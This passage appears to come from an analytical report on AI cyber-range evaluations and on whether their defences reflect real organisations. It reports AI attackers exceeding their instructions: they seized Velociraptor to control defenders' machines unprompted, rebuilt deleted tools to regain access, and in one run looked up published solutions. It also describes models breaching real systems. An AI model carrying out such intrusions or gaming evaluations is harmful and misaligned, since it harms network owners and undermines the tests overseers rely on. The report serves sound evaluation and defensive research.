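The router was misconfigured and let the models' machine send traffic that falsely appeared to come from inside the network. The models could therefore reach the domain controllers and other protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing servers. They still had no passwords, but AISI treats this as a start from assumed breach, as in the second half of CISA's test at the water utility. This makes the results weak evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

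Zero Energy still contained this mistake even though AISI spent five months building it and had outside experts review the design. Organisations with less time and expertise presumably make similar mistakes.

The network was also smaller than a real one, so an attacker had less to search. But it had no employees to phish and none of the forgotten old servers that helped intruders in many of the real breaches.

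AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. This is a reasonable description of what the models can do, but their success rate could be lower than 12 out of 12 on a better-configured network, since the router mistake, the missing updates and the lack of Credential Guard all made the attack easier.

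### What counts as a hardened target

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI describes the services in Zero Energy as hardened, but the same model beat them 11 times. The two evaluators probably use "hardened" for different levels of defence.

The difference between "hardened" and "defended" matters because OpenAI's safety framework uses "hardened" in its definition of "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card rates the Astra and Sol models as Critical, according to Thesis9, and AISI says its results support the rating. That criterion doesn't require anyone to be watching the target, so a model could meet it on an unwatched network like Zero Energy. A buyer who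 takes "hardened" to mean "defended by a SOC" would read too much into the rating.

### Adding an AI defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tests what happens when a defender responds during an attack. The study first measured an AI attacker on ranges without a defender. On Dante, a training network of 15 machines, the attacker found 52% of the flags, hidden pieces of text that prove access. On MHBench, an open-source platform, it found 67 of 164 flags (41%) across eight scenarios. It also took over every CYBER RANGES scenario it attempted; CYBER RANGES is a company that runs exercises for armed forces, governments and businesses.

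The researchers then placed AI defenders on some of the same networks. On MHBench they compared three arrangements:

- one defender on a machine that sits on an important route through the network
- a separate defender on every machine, with no coordination between them
- one defender with full administrator rights over the whole network

With the most effective arrangement, the attacker's share of flags fell from 100% to zero on both a six-machine and a 30-machine network. On a military scenario from CYBER RANGES, the attacker took none of the 16 machines, down from all 16. On an enterprise scenario, it took 45% fewer machines and progressed a third as fast.

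The study sums this up as success rates of 41–100% without defenders and 0–55% with them. The two ranges don't cover the same scenarios, so the study doesn't show a defender cutting a 41% success rate to zero. The 41% is an average over eight MHBench scenarios, while the drops to zero happened on networks where the attacker had previously found everything.

The 55% figure seems to come from the enterprise scenario, where the attacker took 11 of 13 machines when there was no defender. A 45% reduction would leave six machines, which is 55% of 11 but only 46% of 13, so the figure is probably a share of the machines taken without a defender, not of the whole network.

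The 0–55% range also leaves out a failed defence. The defender in the CYBER RANGES results above was Claude Opus 4.6. Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, also tried its own smaller model, alias2-mini. On the enterprise scenario, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malware that Opus had left. But it failed to change passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker again took 11 of 13 machines. The quarantines at Interserve and in Nevada likewise detected the intruder and removed something without stopping the attack.

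The AI defenders changed settings and closed weaknesses as well as watching for attacks. On MHBench, they finished their initial work within the first 3 to 15 minutes of a 60-minute session. An attacker might therefore have found nothing either because the defender noticed it or because the defender had already fixed the flaws it needed. This kind of defence differs from a fully working tool backed by a SOC, because a SOC analyst rarely has the authority to reconfigure a whole network in 15 minutes.

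### Wazuh, Velociraptor and two very different networks

Several of the same researchers later gave the AI defender proper security software. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026), the defender had Wazuh, which collects records from each machine and raises alerts; Velociraptor, which lets investigators examine and control machines remotely; and Elasticsearch, which stores and searches logs.

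Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker in all 20 runs, imitating five well-known state hacking groups. With two networks and two defender models, that works out to one run per combination. The defender started 30 minutes early and used the time to change passwords, tighten firewall rules and check settings. Both sides then operated for about five and a half hours. The attacker counted as successful if it gained domain-level control or spread to at least three machines.

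The attacker succeeded in all ten runs on an enterprise network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. It failed in all ten runs on a military network, where the defender either held it off or reached a stalemate. The result on each network was the same regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which model defended.

In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over Velociraptor and used it to control the defender's machines, though nothing in the attacker's instructions had suggested this. Velociraptor can run commands on every machine that has its agent, and defenders expect to see its traffic, so taking it over is more useful to an attacker than switching it off. An otherwise identical range without Velociraptor would not have offered this route, so adding a security tool can also make a network easier to attack.

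The ten successes on the military range are weaker evidence for AI defenders than they seem. Balassone and colleagues report that in the earlier study, an AI attacker facing no defender needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military range, compared with four hours for an enterprise one. If the new study used the same military range, as seems likely, five and a half hours would probably have been too short for a full takeover even with no defender. However, the attacker could succeed without a full takeover, so it might still have had enough time.

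Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions wouldn't have changed the results, because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans. That may be true of a network the defender had already tightened, but every run had a defender, so the study has no undefended run of the same length for comparison. It shows that the choice of network made a large difference to the results, but not how much the defender contributed. It also misstates the earlier finding as a cut in success rates *by* 0–55%, when the earlier paper reported a cut *to* 0–55%.

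### A commercial tool that became stricter between runs

Wazuh and Velociraptor follow rules that their operators set. Leading commercial products also act in ways their operators haven't specified, and a range with only open-source tools can't test how an attacker copes with that. For *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) built a lab of seven Windows machines and one Linux machine around Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that includes the endpoint agent.

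The attacker was NodeZero, an automated attack product from Horizon3.ai, where both researchers work. They wanted to compare how well AI models choose Defender's settings, so the models under test were on the defending side. The researchers left Defender's automated response at its default, full automation.

In early trials, alerts from successive attacks built up until Defender rated the machines as high risk. Its automated response then restricted user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal passwords and move between machines. Several attacks in a row produced almost no results. Horizon3.ai sells NodeZero, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate how well Defender stopped it.

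Of all these ranges, this is the clearest case of commercial software stopping an automated attacker without an analyst. However, Prinos and Brush were not trying to measure this effect and give no success rate. NodeZero is also a known product, and a model that writes new tools as it goes might be harder to recognise.

The researchers began to clear alerts, close incidents and reset the risk ratings after each experiment. This was a sensible way to make their runs comparable, but it meant that each later experiment measured an attack on a network with no recent alerts or incidents on record. An intruder who returns to a real network after a failed attempt may face a tool that has already raised its risk ratings. However, an analyst who wrongly closes real alerts as false alarms might reset the tool much as the researchers did.

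The 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs on the Zero Energy range can't have fitted into four days one after another, so AISI presumably ran several copies of the network at once. The endpoint protection in a fresh copy would have no record of earlier attacks. If the protection's behaviour depended on past alerts, as Defender's does, the number and order of runs on each copy could have changed the score.

The study also shows how hard it is to define a fully configured tool. Microsoft's endpoint product has more than 100 baseline settings. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be about 10^30 combinations. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft recommends a trial like Rapid7's, with 30 days in audit mode before blocking. A range has no real business software for blocking to disrupt, so its builder can turn on far more blocking than most companies could tolerate.

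A security tool can fail even with everything turned on. Karantzas and Patsakis, cited by Prinos and Brush, tested 11 commercial EDR products against four simulated attacks, and most of the products neither blocked nor logged most of the attacks.

### How many ranges are fully configured

| Range | Tools | Mode | Who watches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | None | – | Nobody | Solved in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, 6 of 10 in May |
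| Cooling Tower (AISI) | None | – | Nobody | Unsolved in April 2026, solved in 3 of 10 runs in May |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Endpoint protection on a hardened network | Automated | Nobody | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, static | No AI defender | – | Nobody | 41–100% success |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, defended | AI defender that changes settings | Defender blocks | AI model | 0–55% success, but 11 of 13 machines lost with the smaller defender |
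| Enterprise network (Balassone and colleagues) | Wazuh, Velociraptor, Elasticsearch | Tools report, defender blocks | AI model | Attacker succeeded in 10 of 10 |
| Military network (Balassone and colleagues) | Wazuh, Velociraptor, Elasticsearch | Tools report, defender blocks | AI model | Attacker succeeded in 0 of 10 |
| Commercial EDR lab (Prinos and Brush) | Microsoft Defender XDR | Automated response fully on, other settings varied | Software only | Defender shut down several early attacks in a row |

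A fully configured range would be free of all six failing states, and none of the eight set-ups in the table meets that standard.

The first two ranges and the static tests had no active defence, and nobody monitored Zero Energy. The networks with Wazuh come closest to an actively defended network because an AI defender read the alerts and could act on them, though the tools couldn't respond on their own. The commercial EDR lab had the strongest automatic response, but it had no SOC and the attacker wasn't one of the AI models under test.

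The missing combination matters because blocking and watching can strengthen each other. Suppose a tool in block mode stops 30% of attacks, and a SOC without it also stops 30%. If they work independently, together they stop 51% (1 − 0.7²). If each block also gives the SOC an alert and more time to respond, they could stop far more. If the SOC learns of attacks only from the tool and misses whatever the tool misses, they could stop far fewer. Zero Energy tests a tool without a watcher, and the runs with Wazuh test a watcher without a tool that blocks on its own, so their scores can't be combined to predict how a model would do against both.

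## Whether fully configured range defences overstate what intruders face

The argument that fully defended ranges make AI intruders look too weak has three steps. In many breached organisations, security tools were missing, switched off, set to report attacks without blocking them, or not monitored by anyone. Few of those organisations resembled a range where every tool works and somebody answers every alert. A model's success rate in such a range is therefore lower than it would be against real organisations.

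This argument mostly concerns ranges that testers haven't built yet, such as the actively defended ones that AISI plans. It matters more the better those ranges' defences work.

The third step follows only if failing tools are common among the model's targets and the model does much better against them.

### An invented mix of targets

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of runs against tools that block attacks and that somebody watches. It succeeds in 50% against detect-only tools that nobody watches, and in 80% where machines have no agents. Suppose also that these three kinds of organisation make up 50%, 20% and 30% of its targets. Its expected success rate is

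0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 39%

All of these numbers are invented. A tester who used only the fully defended range would have measured 10%, about a quarter of the true rate. Other mixes of targets give very different answers:

| Working and watched | Detect-only and unwatched | No agents | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 95% | 3% | 2% | 13% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 16% |
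| 80% | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 39% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The true rate would be double the measured one only if about one target in seven lacked agents, or one in four had detect-only tools that nobody watched.

The success rates matter as much as the shares. If the model succeeded in 90%, 95% and 100% of runs in the three states, the original mix would give an overall rate of 94%, and testing only on the fully defended range would give nearly the same result.

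The shares also have to be shares of attacks rather than of organisations, because an attacker who scans the internet for easy victims will encounter more failing tools than one who picks victims from a list.

### Breached organisations are not typical

The evidence for failing tools may overstate how common they are, because it comes largely from organisations that suffered a breach, and failing tools are one reason they did. In the invented mix, organisations without agents make up 30% of targets but account for 24 of the 39 percentage points of success. An incident responder who investigated those breaches would therefore find agents missing in 62% of them.

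Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its cases, less than half of that. If intruders succeed against 10% of targets with agents and 80% of those without, and no tools are detect-only, the selection correction implies that only about 5% of all targets lack agents. The expected success rate would then be about 13%. Even if gaps helped intruders more than this, the ceiling of 1.42 derived from the same cases would limit the rate to about 14%.

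So coverage gaps alone probably can't explain the difference between 10% and 39%, unless AI intruders exploit them much better than humans do. The rest of the difference would have to come from detect-only tools, unread alerts, removable agents and broad exclusions. No caseload shows how common all of these are among targets.

Some evidence suggests that these failures are also common outside incident responders' caseloads. Picus Security's customers had not been selected because of a breach, and their tools raised alerts for only 14% of simulated attacks. Of the two organisations that CISA attacked at the same time, one isolated machines within 20 minutes and the other never responded, according to IntelFusions. Both groups had volunteered for testing, so neither is a random sample. Fully configured ranges probably still overstate the defences intruders face, though by less than the breach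 caseloads alone would suggest.

### Important targets may have better defences

A second objection is that, although many small companies have poor defences, most of the possible damage lies elsewhere, for example at banks and power companies. If 95% of these critical organisations had working, watched tools, 4% had unwatched detect-only tools and 1% had no security agents, the model's success rate against them would be 12.3%, close to the 10% from the fully defended range.

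If one attack in 20 targets a critical organisation, and a successful attack there does 100 times as much damage as one elsewhere, critical organisations would suffer fewer than 2% of the successful attacks but about 62% of the damage. A forecast of total damage would then depend mainly on the 12.3% success rate against critical organisations, while a forecast of the number of victims would depend almost entirely on the 39% rate against other organisations.

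It is less clear how well real critical organisations are defended. The breaches at Ireland's health service and a US federal agency show that important organisations can have failing security tools, but not how often they do. Intruders can also reach larger organisations through smaller ones. CISA's red team, for instance, moved from a federal agency into a partner organisation.

There may also be targets that a model can't beat, however they are configured. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real software and devices, with no planted flaws. The model solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group. These challenges test whether a model can break a particular product, not whether it can get through a monitored network. Still, the overall solve rate of 38% is a poor forecast for systems in the hardest group, so separate results for each kind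 of target would be more useful.

### Limits of capability and forecasts of harm

Some tests are meant to measure what a model can do, not to predict what will happen to ordinary organisations. OpenAI says its safety framework is a guide for spotting progress in capabilities and planning its response. One criterion for its "Critical" level is that a model can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The number of companies that leave their tools in detect-only mode doesn't affect whether a model meets this criterion, so testers should make the defences as strong as they can when testing for it.

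A model that gets past a blocking tool and an alert SOC would usually get past a neglected tool too, but a failure against strong defences is much less informative about weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, but it was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, with an internal OpenAI model doing most of the work. Its score of zero on a hardened range therefore did not mean that real networks were safe from it.

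OpenAI's framework partly allows for this because it has a lower level, "High", which OpenAI had already assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol. A company with only one threshold, set by performance against hardened targets, might add safeguards long after its models had become dangerous to organisations with weaker defences.

In practice, people use the same results for both purposes. AISI designed Zero Energy as a test of capability, but Constantin reports that the NCSC responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice is reasonable because the models succeeded. Had they failed, the same organisations might have been reassured, even though the result would have given those with failing tools no information about their own risk.

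### What small, clean networks leave out

Real SOCs have to find attacks among a huge number of harmless events. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of SOC alert logs in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of those alerts, or between two and 13 a day, came from real attacks.

A range without staff or ordinary business activity produces almost no false alerts, which makes its defenders look better than they would be at work. Suppose an intruder sets off 40 alerts in a day, and a defender has time to open 200. In the range, the defender can open all 40. If the same 40 alerts arrived among 24,000 others and the defender opened 200 at random, the chance of opening at least one of the 40 would be about 28%. Real analysts use priority levels instead of choosing at random, which should improve their chances, but they also misjudge some of the alerts they open.

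Other omissions make a range harder to attack than a real network. Zorz notes, for example, that Zero Energy lacks real users and legacy systems.

Zero Energy's lack of cloud services could help either attackers or defenders. Cloud accounts gave CISA's red team access to mailboxes at both organisations, but AISI notes that most organisations also use cloud-based security tools, which Zero Energy didn't have.

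A larger network generally favours the defender. In *AgentCyberRange*, a set of eight ranges built at Fudan University, 113 of the 156 machines aren't part of the planned attack route. The AI systems wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. The best of them, GPT-5.5, achieved 32% of the goals inside the networks when it had only the address of the entry point, and 46% when it also had a map and hints about the weaknesses. Some of that difference reflects the effort of searching. A small range requires less searching, which makes the intruder look stronger.

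Nobody has measured whether these effects cancel out. A fully defended range doesn't necessarily understate attackers' success, because its small size might offset the effect of its working tools. Testers can add most of what is missing. For example, they could replay recorded office traffic to create false alerts, or add an unpatched server and see how much the score changes.

### One gap and a tireless search

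Average coverage can mislead even when it is accurate, because one unprotected machine may be enough for an intruder. An AI model can check every machine, however repetitive the work, so a company with 99.5% coverage, which would count as "working" in the weighted calculation, may be more like one with no security agents.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* gives a small example from a network with two web servers and four databases. An AI defender secured one web server within about five minutes, but the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, used the same software flaw to break into the other, found sign-in keys there and reached all four databases.

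Whether a search succeeds also depends on what happens when the intruder touches protected machines along the way. Suppose one of *N* machines is unprotected and the intruder checks them in random order. Each check of a protected machine has a probability *q* of ending the attack, because the tool or the SOC throws the intruder out. The chance of reaching the unprotected machine is

(1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*) / (*Nq*)

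With 200 machines, this is about 43% when *q* is 1% and about 10% when *q* is 5%. If nobody responds and the tools don't block, *q* is zero and a patient intruder always finds the gap.

So a single gap is far more dangerous in an unwatched network than in a watched one, and intruders gain most from patience when nobody is monitoring the network. The formula understates an intruder's chances in one respect, because an intruder can recognise some devices from a distance and go directly to them, as the Akira group did with the webcam. It also doesn't account for intruders who try again after the SOC removes them.

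Current evidence on how AI models search is mixed. When antivirus software deleted their tools, the systems tested in *AgentCyberRange* quickly rewrote them and regained access. But they repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs, which would raise *q* wherever somebody was reading the logs. They had at most two hours per task, whereas GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 42 hours, so newer models may be able to search far more thoroughly.

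### When undefended ranges mislead more

Most people who write about range defences worry that ranges understate what intruders face. AISI said in April that its undefended ranges were easier targets than real networks, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that ranges without defenders offer AI attackers less and less resistance. The Fudan researchers added antivirus software, decoys and a simulated defender to some of their ranges to make them more realistic. None of these three works discusses the risk that added defences are better than those of ordinary organisations.

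In the invented example, a range with no agents would measure a success rate of 80% and the fully defended one 10%. If the true rate is 39%, the undefended range is wrong by 41 percentage points and the defended one by 29. The defended range has the larger error as a ratio, because it understates success by a factor of about four, while the undefended range overstates it by a factor of about two. The error in percentage points matters to someone estimating the number of victims among 1,000 targets, but the ratio might matter more to someone deciding whether a risk is negligible.

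If the true rate is 13%, as the Sophos caseload would suggest, the undefended range is far less accurate than the defended one on either measure. It would be off by 67 percentage points, compared with three.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, is more sceptical about the danger as a whole. In his blog post *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he argues that people massively overestimate the impact of AI-assisted attacks, that most criminals haven't adopted generative AI, and that familiar defences stop even the fastest automated attacks. If he is right, a forecast of harm has to multiply any success rate by a small number of attempts.

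The number of attempts is a separate question, though, and could change quickly as AI attacks get cheaper. On the success rate, Hutchins' examples partly support the case for testing failing defences. Automated attacks have always hit the easiest victims, and by his estimate WannaCry reached between three and 16 million computers through a single flaw in file-sharing software. If familiar defences work as well as Hutchins believes, attacks succeed much less often against organisations that have them running than against those that don't, so a test of only one group would be a bad guide to the other.

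### A test with several defence states

Testers could measure most of this by running the same model on the same network several times, changing one feature of the defences at a time, and publishing the result for each state. Readers could then weight the results by how common each state is in their own sector.

| State | Tool | Coverage | Response to alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully working | Blocks | Every machine | Isolation within 20 minutes |
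| Detect-only | Reports | Every machine | Isolation within 20 minutes |
| Unwatched | Blocks | Every machine | None |
| Detect-only and unwatched | Reports | Every machine | None |
| Coverage gap | Blocks | All but one server | Isolation within 20 minutes |
| Weakened | Blocks, with one broad exclusion | Every machine | Isolation within 20 minutes |
| Removable | Blocks, without tamper protection | Every machine | Isolation within 20 minutes |
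| Absent | None | None | None |

Most rows differ from a fully working defence in one respect, but "Detect-only and unwatched" differs in two, because blocking and watching can each compensate for the loss of the other. Losing either one might raise a model's success rate from 10% to only 20%, while losing both might raise it to 50%. A test that changed only one feature at a time would miss this combined effect.

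In the "removable" row, the security agent starts out enabled and the model has a chance to disable it, as many human intruders do.

A simple script could stand in for the SOC by isolating a machine a fixed time after the first serious alert. It would be cheaper than hiring analysts and would respond the same way in every run. The tester could also vary the delay, from 20 minutes, the water utility's slowest response, to the 58 hours at Capita. But analysts sometimes mistake real alerts for false ones, so the tester would need to make the script miss some.

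Prinos and Brush show why each run also needs careful checks and records. Commercial tools act on their own, so a tester who switches on a rule and then sees an attack fail can't assume that the rule stopped it. Their system matches each step of the attack with the tool's records and flags steps that succeeded although a rule should have stopped them. Before each experiment, it also checks that every machine is reachable and its agent is healthy, and afterwards it restores the original settings.

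The tester should decide in advance how to count broken runs. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, eight of ten runs by Claude Opus 4.5 on one network ended early because of lost connections and stalled tools. Counting those runs as wins for the defence would make the network look much safer than it was. In another run, the attacker looked up published solutions, and the researchers discarded the flags it gained that way.

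### The nearest existing tests

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes closest to this design. It kept the attacker and the networks the same and varied how many machines had an AI defender.

| Defence | Flags taken, six-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Every machine defended | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

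The study's introduction gives the rate without defences as 100% on both networks, but its detailed results show 20 of 30 flags captured on the larger one.

Defending one machine barely helped on the larger network, where ten web servers had the same flaw. One of these defenders locked itself out of the server it was protecting. The results fit the view that partial coverage is worth much less than its average suggests, but the study tested only the two ends of the coverage scale. It didn't test anything like the 95% or 99% coverage that is more common in real organisations.

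The zeros are also less realistic than they look. On the larger network, the defenders set every machine to refuse network traffic by default, which made all the servers unreachable. A company that did this to its web servers would keep out its customers as well as intruders. No working organisation could use a defence this strong, so the result shows how far a range can overstate the defences that intruders face.

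*AgentCyberRange* is less useful for comparing defence states. Four of its eight ranges require the attacker to get past security software, but those four also have different machines and flaws from the others, so a lower score on one of them could come from the software or from the rest of the network.

AISI also plans to track how AI-led penetration tests perform on real-world systems. Such tests would directly measure how AI performs against the defences organisations actually have, including any that are misconfigured, disabled or detect-only. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cites an early example in which a system called ARTEMIS tested a university network of 8,000 machines and did better than nine of ten human participants. However, the organisations that volunteer would not be typical, and their SOCs might watch more closely if they knew about the test.

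### How many runs a test needs

Small numbers of runs can hide large differences. If a model fails in all 12 runs against a fully working defence, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. This is because a model with a 22% success rate would fail 12 times in a row about one time in 20:

0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

The upper limit falls to about 10% after 30 runs without a success, 5% after 59 and 1% after about 300. A tester who sees no successes in a dozen runs therefore can't tell a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, and that difference would matter a great deal to an attacker with 100 targets.

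Comparing two states can take many runs. If the true rates were 10% and 50%, a test with 12 runs per state would detect the difference less than half the time at the usual significance level. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 20 to 25 runs per state. If the rates were 10% and 20%, it would take about 200 per state.

Running GPT-6.2 Astra 25 times in each of the eight states would cost about $34,000, based on its median cost of $168 a run on Zero Energy. With ten copies of the network running at once, the runs could finish in about two weeks. Doing 200 runs per state would cost about $270,000. These figures exclude building the network, software licences and staff, but running the model isn't the main obstacle to finding large differences.

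Results vary between runs. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 failed to break into one server when it used a standard attack program, then succeeded in another run by writing its own exploit. It achieved an average of 32% of the goals per run, but 44% of them at least once across three runs. An attacker who can try again benefits from this variation. With a 10% success rate and three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 27%, though a real SOC might learn from the first attempt.

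But more runs on one network can't show how the model would do on another. In the Fudan tests, the best systems took over nearly all of some ranges and made no progress past the entry point in others. Five runs on each of five networks would usually be better evidence about organisations in general than 25 runs on one.

Extra runs also don't reduce the uncertainty in the shares. With 12 runs in each of the three states in the invented example, the 39% would have a margin of error from chance of about 12 percentage points either way, while the mixes in the table range from 10% to 50%. After a few dozen runs, a tester who wanted a better forecast would learn more by asking insurers or security vendors how many of their customers' tools are blocking, complete and watched.
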